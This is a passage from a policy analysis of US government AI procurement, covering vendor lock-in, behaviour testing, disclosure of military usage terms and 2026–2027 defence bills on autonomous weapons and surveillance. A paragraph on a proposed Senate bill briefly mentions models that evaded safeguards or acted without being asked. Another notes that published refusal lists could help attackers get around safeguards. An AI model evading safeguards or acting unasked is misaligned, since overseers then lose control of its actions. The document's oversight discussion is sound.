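Governments can reduce lock-in by including the right to switch vendors in their contracts. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and models and require vendors to pass on what they have learned. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, where Claude was hardest to replace.

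In response to draft guidance from the Biden administration, Eyre proposed more specific terms. Agencies would buy cloud services from more than one provider and ban egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers to move their data out. A vendor could use government data only for the service it was providing, so an incumbent could not use it to improve its other products. Cloud companies would also have to treat an agency as well as they treat their own AI businesses. Eyre acknowledges that this last rule may be hard to enforce in individual contracts and would bind only the winning bidder, but expects it could become standard if every bidder had to promise it.

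These terms would reduce some of the costs of replacing a model. An agency could take its files, prompts and test questions to a new supplier, but it would still have to test how the new model responded to them. Portability also makes it as easy to leave a developer over a justified limit as to leave a model over a harmful bias.

Companies are likely to object if portability extends to their intellectual property. The House and Senate defence bills for fiscal year 2027 would presume that the government has broad rights in the technical data contractors deliver, unless a contractor proves otherwise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes this and favours mediation and negotiation about specific gaps. A model developer could make the same argument more forcefully, because its model weights may be its most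 valuable asset. An agency could avoid most of that dispute by asking only for its own prompts, records and tests.

Experience with cloud services suggests that these terms help less than their supporters hope. Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out in early 2024, yet Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that few customers switched. In February 2026 the Pentagon was buying cloud services from several companies, but it had only one frontier model on its classified networks. More encouragingly, Palantir quickly replaced Claude in Maven. Software that can work with several models seems to make replacement easier than a contract that merely permits it does.

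### Testing behaviour as part of approval

FedRAMP and the impact levels don't test whether a model's answers are fair or what it refuses. Congress has begun to change that at the Pentagon. Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 (P.L. 119-60) requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, covering performance, security and "compliance with ethical principles" (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

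Such a test could keep competition from weakening a safety limit. If every model had to refuse to choose targets without human approval, no supplier could win work by dropping that refusal. But officials could use a test to reject models for refusing too much. Hegseth's planned objectivity benchmarks might do this, and China's tests show how a government can use approval to favour its own political views. As a compromise, governments could require the tests and give agencies the results without setting a pass mark.

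Keeping up with new models is a more practical problem. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the framework is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. GPT-5.6 reached civilian agencies within about four weeks of its clearance for general release. If five developers each released a model every quarter, evaluators would have 20 models to test each year, plus any versions that hosts had changed.

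The law also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out some of the most consequential uses, such as a tool that 40 intelligence analysts use to choose targets. It is unclear how the Pentagon would assess these smaller systems.

Agencies already have some of what they need. The Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model before approving it, and reviewers in FedRAMP 20x have worked faster with automated evidence. An evaluator could rerun the same few thousand prompts, including paired ones like Rickman's, on every new version.

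Testing also costs money, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate's defence bill would give that office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons function as expected in realistic conditions.

### Publishing terms and changes

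The public knows the Pentagon's terms with its AI suppliers mostly from press releases, court records and the excerpts OpenAI chose to publish. If the Pentagon published its usage terms, and developers described how their government models differed from their commercial ones, outsiders could see which safety limits remained. A developer could also see whether it was being asked to give up a limit that a rival had kept.

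The closest proposal in Congress would give the Pentagon much more information about its suppliers' models, but might give the public none. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights and report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours, report worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

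Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed list of what a military model refuses could help an enemy predict how the military works or help an attacker get around the safeguards. Congress has dealt with a similar problem over autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified explanation within 30 days of waiving its own rules on these weapons, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon could describe a model's terms and changes in the same way, with a public summary and the sensitive details for Congress.

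Disclosure doesn't ensure that agencies act on what they learn. FedRAMP warned agencies about the unanswered questions over Microsoft's GCC High, but they kept using it. A published usage policy would have more effect if agencies could realistically switch to another supplier, which is one way more suppliers could support safety.

### Limits written by Congress

A law can protect a safety limit from competition between suppliers because it applies whichever model the government uses. It would also narrow the contracts developers have already signed. A contract that allows the Pentagon "lawful operational use" of a model would not cover a use that Congress later forbids.

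Congress considered several such laws in 2026. POGO, a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, published the table's vote counts in September. The other details come from Basumallik and colleagues, the Arms Control Association and Vincent.

| Measure | Main effect on military AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Requires assessment of AI models and notice to Congress of waivers for autonomous weapons | In force |
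| House defence bill for 2027 (H.R. 8800) | Gives the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous-weapons policy and preserve human command responsibility | Passed the House 216 to 212 on 22 July |
| Senate defence bill for 2027 (S. 4784) | Sets standards for human judgement and testing, and bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Approved in committee; a 50 to 46 vote failed to bring it to the floor |
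| Gillibrand's bill of 2 June | Bans the use of AI to target nuclear weapons | Introduced; the committee left this ban out |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Requires large AI contractors to report incidents and worrying model behaviour | Proposed in the Senate |

The Senate bill is the most detailed attempt to settle the argument over autonomous weapons. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill writes the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

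These rules are looser than the limit Anthropic wanted. A weapon that chose and struck targets on its own, while an officer watched and could stop it, might satisfy the Senate bill but violate Anthropic's usage policy. The bill keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, and urges the military to take full advantage of autonomous systems. Basumallik and colleagues add that the bill does not address the Pentagon's existing power to waive its review process, so that power may or may not survive.

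The Senate text would do even less for Anthropic's other limit, on surveillance of Americans. Its protections are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, according to the Arms Control Association. To settle that part of the dispute, Congress would have to say whether agencies may buy people's location and browsing records and use a model to combine them.

Detailed laws can also become outdated. A rule that suits today's models might block a safer system in two years, or miss a danger nobody had foreseen. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting a strict rule expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. But Congress might fail to renew a rule that was working.

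Purchasing law offers some evidence that legal limits work when officials can check them. The defence act for 2019 effectively barred the government from using certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. An inspector can find a forbidden product on a network much more easily than a forbidden use of a permitted model, especially when the records are classified. A ban on mass surveillance would therefore need an inspector who was allowed to see those records.

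Democrats in both chambers opposed the 2027 defence bill because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans arranged to attach a voter-identification measure that had stalled in the Senate, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. POGO noted that negotiators could still work from the Senate committee's text without a full Senate vote. Negotiators were reconciling the two versions in early October. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put stronger limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.
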